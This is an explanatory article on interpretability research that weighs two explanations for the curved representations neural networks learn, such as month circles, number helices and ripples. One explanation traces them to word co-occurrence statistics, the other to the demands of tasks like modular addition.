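# Do curved features in neural networks come from training-data statistics or from the tasks the network performs?

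## Curved features and the question of where they come from

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. It represents each word as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the vectors of related words often form orderly patterns. The vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order, and those for whole numbers follow a helix. At least one model tracks how many characters are on the current line of text, and its vectors for that count lie along a rippled curve. These shapes emerged during training rather than by design, through many small adjustments that improved the network's predictions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks, have offered different explanations for them. One is that the curves reflect regularities in the training text. Another is that they form because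 some calculation requires them, such as working out which month comes five months after November.

### Vectors, probes and interventions

Before a language model processes text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives the model an integer for each token instead of its letters. The model then looks up a vector for each integer, called the token's embedding. The embedding doesn't depend on context, so "May" has the same one in "May 5th" and "May I come in?"

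Most of the models in this literature are transformers. Each transformer layer reads the vector at every token position and adds two things to it. Attention adds context from earlier positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds a transformation of what is already there. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and a statement like "the months form a circle at layer 7" describes the residual stream at that depth.

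Nobody can picture thousands of dimensions, so researchers plot vectors on two or three principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. The published pictures of circles are plots of this kind, and they can mislead. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah warned that people who see a clean shape on the first few components are tempted to dismiss the remaining dimensions as noise, when those dimensions may be essential to the geometry.

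A probe is a simple model, often just a weighted sum of a vector's entries, that researchers train to read some quantity from the network's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that later parts of the network use it. To test that, researchers use interventions, in which they overwrite part of a vector in the middle of a run, for instance with its value from a different prompt, and check whether the output changes.

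### Months, numbers and character counts

The best-known curved features are those for weekdays and months. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension, without naming the concepts in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each internal vector as a sum of only a few of them. If the model represents a concept on a circle, two directions are enough to span the plane, but most points would need both, and the autoencoder's training penalises every extra direction it uses. So it tends to learn many directions that fan out around the circle, each close to its neighbours.

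Engels and colleagues searched for such features by grouping dictionary directions that point nearly the same way, rebuilding the model's vectors from one group at a time, and examining the result on its principal components. In GPT-2, a small, older model, they found weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. In the larger Mistral 7B, they found weekdays and months. The circles usually appear on the second and third components. The first component tracks how strongly the feature is active, so the full shape is closer to a cone than a ring.

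They also scored the groups automatically. One score measures how far a flat cloud of points breaks down into two independent quantities, such as latitude and longitude. The other measures how far it breaks down into a mixture of things that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. A genuine two-dimensional feature should not break down in either way. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, so the scores distinguish them from most other groups. Engels and colleagues could not explain why they found so few other interpretable shapes.

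Numbers have a more complicated shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, ran GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on the integers from 0 to 360 and found two patterns in the vectors that represent them. For the numbers up to 99, the first principal component rises in nearly a straight line. The vectors also have components that repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which numbers with the same last digit share. A line combined with a circle gives a helix. Their formula for the vector of a number a is a weighted sum of a and the pairs cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair is a Fourier feature, which means it varies periodically with a.

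*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of 17. This number sits at position 1 on the circle of period 2, at 2 on the circle of period 5, at 7 on the circle of period 10 and at 17 on the circle of period 100. The circle of period 100 is partly the researchers' choice, since Kantamneni and Tegmark included it both because the signal was strong and because people write numbers in base 10.

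The rippled curve appears when Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, reads text with a fixed line width. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) averaged the residual stream separately for each line position from 1 to 150 characters. The 150 averages trace a single twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95% of their variation. Researchers keep finding other shapes. For example, *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) describes models that place the objects of the night sky on a sphere.

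### What a curve adds to a line

A common working assumption in interpretability is the linear representation hypothesis: a concept is a direction, and the further a vector reaches along it, the more strongly the concept is present. Months show where a single direction runs out. Number them from m = 0 for January to m = 11 for December and place each one at

x = cos(2πm/12), y = sin(2πm/12).

January lands at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1). Every month is 0.52 away from its neighbours, including December and January, which would be at opposite ends of a straight line. Neither coordinate alone identifies the month, since February and December both have an x of 0.87. No weighted sum of x and y recovers the month number either, because the number has to drop from 11 to 0 between December and January; the best such sum accounts for about 63% of its variance. Moving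 forward one month, however, is the same operation everywhere on the circle, a turn of 30 degrees.

A linear probe can still read x and y, and the circle lies in a flat plane. Olah's post in the Anthropic update, a response to Engels and colleagues, separates two claims that had both been called "linear". The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and that scaling one changes only its intensity. A circle needs two dimensions, but it can still add and scale in this way. Engels and colleagues accept this, and a footnote in a later version of their paper explains that their title denies only the first claim.

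The geometry also shows that a linear probe can fit well even when a feature is curved. Gurnee and colleagues predicted the character count with a linear probe that explained 98.5% of the variance, although the count lies on a curve. This is possible because a curve can bend in several dimensions while it advances steadily in one, just as you can identify a step on a spiral staircase by its height alone.

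### Two explanations

On the input-statistics view, curved representations mainly reflect regularities in the training data, regardless of how the network later uses them. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Wikipedia text, January appears in the same passages as February and December more often than with August. Compressing such patterns could be enough to make a network represent the months in a ring. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a mathematical theory that covers months, years and places.

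On the task-demand view, curved representations arise mainly because a computation the network must perform needs them or is more efficient with them. For example, if months are arranged on a circle, a turn of 30 degrees moves any month forward by one. This is convenient for a network that must add months, so training should favour it. Kantamneni and Tegmark similarly remark that, for numbers, a component of period 2 separates even from odd, and that it is reasonable to think evenness is useful for tasks.

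Different curves can have different explanations. Prieto and colleagues argue that training-data statistics explain the curve for months of the year, but in the same paper they describe other structures that "arise for functional reasons". The two explanations lead to different predictions in unusual conditions. If statistics are enough, a circle should appear even in a model too simple to do any arithmetic, as long as it learns from ordinary text. If task demands are enough, a circle should appear in a network whose training data contain no circular pattern, as long as its task wraps around like a clock.

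### Shape, origin and use

Arguments about curved features often confuse three questions that need different evidence: what shape the representation has, why training produced it, and whether the network uses it. Plots and probes give evidence about shape, while interventions give evidence about use. To learn why training produced the shape, researchers mostly have to change the training and see what representation results.

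Even the shape of a feature can be uncertain. The seven weekdays give seven clumps of points, and researchers draw the ring through them. In the same Anthropic update, Olah proposed a test: if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would favour a continuous feature over a collection of separate ones. Engels and colleagues saw this kind of shift in Mistral 7B, with phrases such as "very late on Monday". Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured it in Llama-3.1-8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Clock times moved the vectors by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, and "very rainy", a phrase unrelated to time, moved them about as much. Neighbouring weekdays are 44 to 60 degrees apart. They conclude that the weekdays behave like seven discrete states that happen to sit in a circle.

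*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) identifies twelve one-dimensional month-related features in a sparse autoencoder and uses features of this kind to rebuild the curved structure of dates. A circle on a plot is therefore compatible with a network whose basic units are all single directions.

Finding a curved feature doesn't establish whether or how the network uses it. GPT-2 has clear circles for weekdays and months, yet when Engels and colleagues gave it prompts like "Two days from Monday is", it got only 8 of 49 right for weekdays and 10 of 144 for months. Random guessing among the days or months would get about 7 and 12, so GPT-2's circles are not helping it add. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B do much better on the same prompts, and interventions on their circles change their answers. But Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B, which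 also has the months on a circle, works out six months after August by ordinary addition. It computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 into February.

Showing that a network uses a curved feature does not settle where the feature came from either, because interventions take place after training has ended. If an intervention shows that later layers read the months circle, training may have built the circle for those layers to use, or the circle may have formed first from the statistics of the text and the later layers then learned to use it. The intervention would give the same result in both cases. A curve that comes from data statistics can also be useful to the network. Karkada and colleagues, who argue for a statistical origin, also think that models use the geometry when they compute.

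A structure can also remain in a network after it stops being useful. Naomi Saphra, a researcher who studies how networks change during training, calls such leftovers vestigial in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). She gives the example of image classifiers, in which some neurons respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. The network performs better if researchers prevent these neurons from forming during training, even though they seem necessary for the task.

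### Why the origin matters for interpretation

To reverse-engineer a network, it helps to know where a shape came from, because that determines how strong a clue the shape is. A network could add months by rotating around a circle, but finding months on a circle is evidence that it does so only if the circle would be unlikely to appear without that algorithm. If ordinary text puts months on a circle anyway, then networks that rotate and networks that don't will both have one, and finding it is no evidence for either. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has the circle but doesn't add months by rotating around it.

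The same problem arises with numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted how often each number occurs in the training text and found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in those counts, without using a network. On their account, finding the same peaks in a model's number embeddings is not reliable evidence that the model has learned remainders.

Knowing where the curves come from would also help researchers make predictions. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Saphra distinguishes how a model works from why it works that way, and argues that the "why" matters for predicting how a model will behave in future. If the text determines the curves, a researcher could predict them from word counts before training anything, and should expect them in every model trained on similar text. If tasks determine them, the curves should appear or disappear depending on what a network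 has to compute, and an unexpected curve would be a good reason to look for a computation that explains it. Karkada and colleagues suggest splitting interpretability into two closely related research programmes, one on how optimisation produces the geometry and the other on how the pieces work together inside the model.

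## The case for data statistics: word co-occurrence predicts circles and ripples

Testing the input-statistics view requires knowing which statistics should produce which shapes. Karkada and colleagues derive the circle of months, the curve of historical years and the ripples on that curve from a single table of word co-occurrence counts. Their proofs concern a much simpler kind of model than a transformer.

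### From word counts to vectors

A word-embedding model assigns one vector to each word in its vocabulary. It has no layers or attention, and it ignores word order. The best-known example is word2vec, from 2013. Training slides a window along the text and, when two words fall inside the same window, adjusts their vectors to raise their dot product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. It lowers the dot product for pairs of words drawn at random. The model therefore learns only from how often pairs of words occur near each other.

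Researchers already knew that word2vec compresses a table of co-occurrence statistics, but not exactly what survives the compression. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found the answer for a close approximation of the algorithm. Their table, M\*, has a row and a column for every word. If P_i is the probability of word i, and P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j in the same window, the entry for the pair is

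M\*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

For two unrelated words, P_ij equals P_i P_j and the entry is 0. The entry is 1 for a pair that occurs together three times as often as chance, and 0.4 for a pair at one and a half times chance. Words that never occur together have an entry of −2, the minimum, and no entry can exceed 2.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues replaced word2vec's training objective with a polynomial that closely approximates it while the vectors are short, and they simplified the weights given to common and rare word pairs. Training then reduces to finding vectors whose dot products reproduce M\* as closely as possible.

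The standard solution to that problem in linear algebra uses the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, that keeps its proportions when you multiply it by the table. The factor by which its size changes is called the eigenvalue. A model with 200 dimensions does best by using the 200 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. A word's coordinate in each dimension is its entry in the corresponding eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue.

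The approximation works well in practice. With two billion tokens of Wikipedia and 200 dimensions, the simplified model completed 65.1% of a standard set of analogies (such as "France is to Paris as Japan is to Tokyo"), against 68.0% for word2vec. Vectors computed directly from M\*, without training, scored 66.3%. The choice of table matters, since vectors computed the same way from an older candidate, which uses the logarithm of P_ij / P_i P_j, scored only 8.4%.

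### Why a cycle becomes a circle

The next ingredient is translation symmetry, which for months means that the entry in M\* depends only on how far apart two months are. January and February have the same value as November and December, or December and January. The month block is therefore circulant, meaning that each row is a copy of the row above, shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front.

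All symmetric circulant tables of the same size share a set of eigenvectors, whatever numbers they contain. These are the sine and cosine waves that fit a whole number of times around the cycle. To see why, multiply the table by such a wave. Each entry of the result is a weighted sum of the wave's values at fixed distances from that position, so the result is a sum of shifted copies of the wave. Shifted copies of a wave add up to another wave with the same period. The table also gives equal weight to steps forward and steps back, so the wave doesn't slide along and only its height changes. If C(d) is the entry for words d places apart on a cycle of n words, the wave that goes round k times has the eigenvalue

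λ_k = Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/n), summed over d = 0, 1, …, n − 1.

Four seasons are enough to show the whole mechanism. Suppose the normalised co-occurrence is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbours and 0.1 for opposites:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

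For k = 0 the wave is constant, (1, 1, 1, 1), and its eigenvalue is 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.9. For k = 1 the eigenvalue is 1 + 0 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.9, which occurs twice, once for the cosine wave (1, 0, −1, 0) and once for the sine wave (0, 1, 0, −1). For k = 2 the wave alternates, (1, −1, 1, −1), and its eigenvalue is 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3.

The constant wave has the largest eigenvalue, but it gives every season the same coordinate. Researchers subtract the average vector before they compute principal components, which removes the constant wave. The two waves that share an eigenvalue then become the first two components. Scaling each of these waves to length 1 and multiplying by √0.9 puts winter at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67). The seasons lie on a circle in the right order, although the model was given no explicit information that they form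 a cycle. The third component puts winter and summer at 0.27 and spring and autumn at −0.27, so in three dimensions the circle bends up and down twice as it goes round.

The prediction could have failed, because the circle comes first in this example only if neighbouring seasons co-occur more than opposite ones. If you swap the 0.4 and the 0.1, the circle's eigenvalue falls to 0.6 and the alternating wave's rises to 1.2. The main component would then separate winter and summer from spring and autumn.

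To get from the month block of the table to the vectors of a model with thousands of words, the theorem assumes that the model has enough dimensions to reproduce M\* exactly. The dot products of the month vectors then equal the month block, and dot products determine the shape of a set of points, up to rotation and reflection. Real models have far fewer dimensions. Karkada and colleagues have a separate argument, based on other seasonal words such as "ski", for why the circle survives in those models.

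### The size of the harmonics

The twelve months have five pairs of waves and a single wave that changes sign each month. The first pair places the months around the familiar circle. The second goes round twice a year, so it gives January and July the same position, and the third goes round three times. These faster waves are called harmonics, and their eigenvalues determine how visible they are.

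In Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the co-occurrence of months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them. They put the year on a scale from −1 to 1, so that a full year has length 2, and write the co-occurrence of two months a distance Δx apart as

C(Δx) = Σ exp(−|Δx + 2n| / σ), summed over all whole numbers n.

The sum is there because a mention of April may sit near the January before it, the January after it, or one further away. The width σ sets how quickly co-occurrence fades. When many words lie close together on the cycle, the nth harmonic has the amplitude

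a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²)), with k_n = πn.

When σ = 0.5, each term in the sum shrinks to 37% of its value with every three months of distance. The first four amplitudes are 0.54, 0.30, 0.21 and 0.16. Variance is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the circle accounts for 54% of the variance, the second harmonic for 17% and the third for 8%. A plot of the first two principal components therefore shows a circle. The third component comes from the second harmonic and rises and falls twice around the circle, as in the seasons example. This gives the months a saddle shape that researchers call a Pringle, after the crisp.

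A clean circle also requires co-occurrence to spread over much of the year. With σ = 0.05, or about nine days, the first two amplitudes are 0.31 and 0.30, so no single plane would stand out.

### Years, ripples and linear probes

Historical years don't wrap around, so the first and last years in the range have neighbours on only one side, and the block of the table is no longer circulant. Karkada and colleagues solved this case too, for an exponential fall-off. The components are still sines and cosines, but because of the edges their frequencies are not whole numbers.

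With σ = 0.5 again and the years rescaled to run from x = −1 to x = 1, the formulas make the first component proportional to sin(2.29x) and the second to cos(3.47x) minus a constant. The first separates early years from late ones, and the second separates the middle of the range from both ends. Plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe whose ends curl slightly inwards. The curve stays open because ordinary text does not link 2020 to 1700 the way it links December to January.

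The ripples are the third and later components. The third is proportional to sin(5.09x), and each later one oscillates faster with a smaller amplitude. A plot of the top two components omits them, so the same vectors can look like a smooth arch in two dimensions and a rippled curve in three. The amplitude of the nth component shrinks slowly, roughly as 1/n, because the exponential fall-off has a sharp peak at zero distance. A fall-off with a rounded top would leave much weaker ripples. The ripples help to tell adjacent years apart, since the slower components put those years in almost the same place, but in this theory that benefit does not cause the ripples.

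Karkada and colleagues extend this explanation to the rippled curve that Gurnee and colleagues found for character counts. The explanation is more speculative here because a count of characters on a line is not a word and has no row in M\*, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly.

The theory also explains why a linear probe can read the year almost perfectly from a horseshoe-shaped curve with ripples. The curve's components are waves, and a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. On a closed cycle, a good approximation takes many waves because position jumps where the cycle restarts. With many evenly spaced words, the first five frequencies together account for only 89% of the variance in position. An open range such as years has no jump, so fewer waves are enough. With σ = 0.5, the first component alone accounts for 92% of the variance in the year, and the first and third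 together account for 98%.

Karkada and colleagues proved a bound on how fast the probe's error must shrink as the probe gets more components. They tested the bound on word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, training each probe on 60 randomly chosen years. The training error fell at about the predicted rate.

### How well the predictions fit ordinary text

Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences in 3.37 million Wikipedia articles, using windows of up to 16 words on either side and giving more weight to closer pairs. The month block of the resulting matrix is close to circulant. The exponential fits it well except on the diagonal, where each month is paired with itself. This mismatch has little effect, because adding the same number to every diagonal entry shifts all the eigenvalues equally and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged.

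They estimated σ from the counts alone, then compared the predicted curves with the word vectors. The frequencies and relative amplitudes match. The absolute sizes usually don't, because the basic theory assumes that M\* has no negative eigenvalues, while in practice about half are negative. When they treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words, the 365 dates also followed the predicted curves.

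The vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 also follow the prediction, but with visible kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has unusually many articles about those years, so their co-occurrences break the symmetry and distort the curve. The kinks are arguably better evidence for the input-statistics view than the smooth parts of the curve, because it is hard to see why calculating with years would cause distortions around 1914 and 1939.

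Karkada and colleagues computed the word vectors in the Wikipedia comparison by factorising M\* directly, without training a model. The match therefore shows that real text has the symmetry, which is important, but it can't show that training leads to these vectors. The argument for that depends on the earlier comparison with word2vec.

A second group, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), reached the same result for months in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* with much less text, 17 million tokens of Wikipedia. Replacing the value for each pair of months with the average for all pairs the same distance apart preserves 87% of the variation in the table. The predicted and actual positions of the months have an average cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.35 after the group shuffled the month labels. The symmetry is only approximate.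 Exact symmetry would make the first four eigenvalues two equal pairs, but they are 2.17, 1.59, 0.88 and 0.76.

Storan and colleagues also extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry. In Bach's 371 chorales, the co-occurrence of two chords stays roughly the same if you transpose or invert both. From this symmetry, the theory predicts the circle of fifths, a ring in which each chord is a fifth above the one before. They found this circle in vectors computed from the chord counts (cosine similarity 0.98) and in ChordBERT, a small transformer for chord sequences (0.91).

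Storan and colleagues' most interesting test uses the stars in the night sky. If the co-occurrence of two stars depends only on the angle between them, the main components should place the stars on a sphere, and later components should be faster waves over that sphere, the counterpart of ripples. Earlier researchers had discovered the sky sphere in language models but described only the sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed their data and found the faster waves, in the predicted order, in five of seven models.

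The evidence from text is weaker here. Storan and colleagues used four star-observing guides out of 24 astronomy books, and chose those four because their word counts already tracked positions in the sky. Even then, the similarity to the true sphere was 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. The Wikipedia sample, 130 times larger, showed no sign of the pattern. They suggest that a large language model has been trained on far more stargazing text, which is plausible but untested.

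For ordinary language models, the main comparison is with Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google. Karkada and colleagues gave it short prompts such as "In the year 1776" and took vectors from its residual stream. Side-by-side plots show the expected circle for months and open curve for years. They also show that years a century apart, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, get similar vectors, which the theory doesn't predict. This happens because Gemma processes a year one digit at a time.

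There is less evidence from text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into a single vector. Karkada and colleagues tested only EmbeddingGemma, and only on US states. Its main components varied slowly across the map, as predicted. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025), Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley found that a text-embedding model from OpenAI arranges colours in a cycle of hues, although wavelength would put them on a line. That fits a theory based on how people write about colour, but the paper does not derive the cycle from word counts.

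The same paper also reports that in GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century seem to follow a logarithmic scale, with larger gaps between more recent years. This fits the theory less well, because under exact translation symmetry the distance between two years should depend only on the interval between them. Text statistics could still cause the uneven spacing, since people may write about recent years in more detail, but the simple version of the theory would not be enough to explain it.

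### From word vectors to deep networks

The main strength of this theory is that the circle, the horseshoe and the ripples all appear in the vectors of a word-embedding model, even though the model never has to add months and has no later layers that could use a circle. So none of these shapes depends on the model having to do arithmetic. Language models train on text with the same statistics, so anyone who thinks their months circle exists for the sake of arithmetic has to explain why the statistics alone wouldn't have produced it.

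The theorem is about word-embedding models, and no one has proved that a transformer's residual stream must reproduce M\*. Storan and colleagues concede that applying their theorems to a language model's activations "rests on an empirical premise". Karkada and colleagues point to earlier findings that language models learn simple statistics, such as those of word pairs, before more complex ones. On their account, circuits that form later build on a geometry already in place.

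*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) supports the first half of that account. It derives approximations of a transformer's weights from corpus statistics, including which token tends to follow which and which tokens usually appear earlier in the same context.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, tested something similar on Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training. For the thousand most frequent tokens, they replaced the output of every attention head with an estimate based on its average behaviour across a corpus. The estimate depends on which tokens are present but not on their order. Until about training step 100, the replacement made almost no difference to the models' predictions, even though the models had already improved a great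 deal. The difference then grew, sharply so as the models began to use patterns in the prompt. Early in training, then, attention adds almost nothing that depends on word order, which makes a transformer more like the models in the theorem.

The comparison is less favourable for fully trained models. Adler and colleagues tried to predict the average vector of each frequent token at every layer, starting from the token embeddings and the network's own weights. They made one prediction using the model's measured average attention, one using word co-occurrence instead, and one using no surrounding context. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors.

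| Source of context | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured average attention | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Word co-occurrence | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| No context | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Co-occurrence reproduces much of the effect of attention in GPT-2 and Gemma-2, as Adler and colleagues say, but it improves on using no context by only about 0.04. In Qwen-3 it does much worse than no context, although they attribute the large errors there to a numerical instability in the first layer. The small gain is not strong evidence against the input-statistics view, because the predictions start from the token embeddings, which may already contain the geometry that co-occurrence would supply. The scores are also averages over a thousand tokens, so they don't isolate any particular circle. But they do support Adler and colleagues' conclusion that co-occurrence alone can't account for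 what the layers do to the geometry.

Storan and colleagues also note that networks trained on modular addition develop Fourier features, where the symmetry comes from the task rather than from text. So a circle of months in Gemma that fits the formula could come from either data statistics or the task. Details such as the relative sizes of the harmonics and the kinks at the world wars could better distinguish the two explanations, but so far researchers have checked them mainly in word vectors.

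## The case for task demands: circles in networks trained on modular addition

Small networks trained on modular addition often place the numbers on circles. Their training examples combine the numbers at random, so nothing in the inputs indicates that 5 is closer to 6 than to 80. But these networks do have a task that could use circles, unlike word-embedding models, which form circles without one.

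The idea that such circles exist because a computation needs them goes back to three papers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that a small transformer had learned. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve the task in an even simpler network and found that ordinary training produces nearly the same weights. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then described a second algorithm that uses the same circles. Later work has mostly tried to explain why training finds these solutions.

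### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to output the remainder when the sum of two numbers from 0 to 112 is divided by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon got all the training pairs right but most of the others wrong. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed jump is known as grokking.

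To find out what had changed, they broke the embeddings down into waves across the 113 numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present to any significant degree, and later parts of the network used five of those six. At frequency k, each step from one number to the next turns k/113 of the way around a circle.

The algorithm is easier to follow with twelve positions. Number the months from 1 this time, so that month m sits at 30m degrees and December is at 0. To find the month five months after November, the network needs to add 330 degrees and 150 degrees. It has no angles to add, only coordinates, which are (0.87, −0.5) for November and (−0.87, 0.5) for the five-month step. The angle-addition identities get around this:

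cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The first gives −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5, and the second gives 0.43 + 0.43 = 0.87 after rounding. The point (−0.5, 0.87) lies at 480 degrees, which is the same angle as 120 degrees, so the answer is April, and wrapping around from December to January takes no extra step.

The network then turns this point into an answer by giving each candidate c, at angle C, a score of cos(A + B − C). This score is the dot product of the computed point and the candidate's point. April scores 1, March and May score 0.87, and October, opposite April on the circle, scores −1. This last step is linear. The attention and MLP layers do the difficult part, which is multiplying the coordinates in the two identities, and they do it approximately.

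With 113 numbers on a single circle, neighbouring points are only 3.2 degrees apart, so the right answer scores 1 and the next-best answers score 0.998. The network widens this gap by adding up the scores from several circles. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 the same answer is almost opposite the right one and scores −0.99. With equal weights on the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.6.

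There is good evidence that this network uses the circles to compute its answers. A weighted sum of those five cosine scores accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs significantly raised the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), while removing everything except those five frequencies lowered it by 70%.

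### Why training would prefer circles to a lookup table

A network could also solve the training examples by memorising them, as Nanda and colleagues' network did at first. The training loss depends only on the training pairs and doesn't directly reward correct answers on other pairs, so something else must favour the general solution.

Nanda and colleagues' explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so weights shrink toward zero unless they keep reducing the loss. They divided training into three phases. The network memorised the pairs in the first 1,400 passes. It then built the circles gradually until about pass 9,400, while its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. That accuracy jumped only in the last phase, when the network lost the memorised solution. The total size of the weights fell as the circles formed and fell faster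 in the last phase, which is consistent with the idea that circles solve the task with smaller weights than memorisation does. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

But weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Gromov trained a two-layer network by plain gradient descent, without regularisation, and it still grokked and learned periodic features.

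Gromov's network also shows that a very simple network can perform the task. Each hidden neuron adds two numbers, one for each input, and squares the total. If those numbers are cos A and cos B, the square contains 2 cos A cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). Squaring therefore produces cos(A + B), which the network needs, along with several terms that it doesn't. Gromov chose each neuron's two input phases (the starting points of its cosine waves) at random and set its output phase to their sum. Across many neurons, the needed terms then reinforce each other and the rest largely cancel. The phases in trained networks approximately satisfied the same condition.

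Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* that networks of this kind need waves to reach the largest possible margin. The margin on one example is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score among the wrong answers, and the network's margin is its smallest margin on any example. Making all the weights larger can increase the margin, so the proof compares networks whose weights have the same overall size. In every network with the largest possible margin, each neuron uses a single frequency, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. A restatement of the theorem in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) includes the phase condition that Gromov had chosen by hand.

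This result is stronger than showing that circles can solve the task. Morwani and colleagues constructed weights that fit every example without concentrating on a few frequencies, but those weights have a smaller margin. The theorem also assumes that the network trains on all possible pairs, so the advantage of waves does not depend on generalising to unseen pairs.

The assumptions are restrictive, though. The network has one hidden layer, its neurons square their inputs, and there are at least 4(p − 1) of them, where p is the modulus. The proof also uses an unusual measure of weight size, which adds up the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, whereas ordinary weight decay adds up squares. The link to training holds for the best possible solution as the regularisation shrinks towards zero, and gradient descent may not reach that solution. The networks Morwani and colleagues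 trained came close to the predicted margin, but this is an experimental result about those networks and not part of the proof.

The theorem doesn't quite describe Nanda and colleagues' transformer either. For a modulus of 113, the theorem requires all 56 frequencies, but the transformer uses five. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found all the frequencies in simple one-layer networks but only three to eight in one-layer transformers. So maximising the margin is a better explanation of why neurons learn waves than of how many waves a transformer learns.

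More recent papers address how gradient descent reaches this solution. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), each neuron starts with a mixture of frequencies, and training suppresses all but one. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the process as a lottery, in which the random starting weights determine which frequency remains in each neuron. Both papers study two-layer networks, so their theory doesn't cover transformers either.

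### Deriving the circle from the symmetry of the task

Hwang and Park (2026) argue in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* that weight decay can explain why a network's embeddings become simple, but not why they become circular. They instead attribute the circle to two rules that modular addition obeys: a + b = b + a, and (a + b) + c = a + (b + c).

They measured how far a network's predictions broke these rules during training. Across 20 runs for each task, networks reached perfect accuracy on unseen examples once the violations fell below a rough threshold. Penalising violations directly made the networks generalise sooner, by up to a factor of a hundred in one setting without weight decay. The network in that setting also learned the task without the penalty. The embeddings usually became visibly circular only later, as they collapsed into fewer dimensions.

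Hwang and Park also derive the shape mathematically. They assume that the numbers lie along a continuous one-dimensional curve, that addition is defined for every point on it and obeys both rules, and that the curve is compact, which here means that it can't extend to infinity. The curve must then be a circle. In a space with many dimensions, the circle can wind around at several rates at once before it returns to its starting point. Hwang and Park call this shape, which several frequencies form together, a closed helix. Unlike the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers in GPT-J, it has no straight component.

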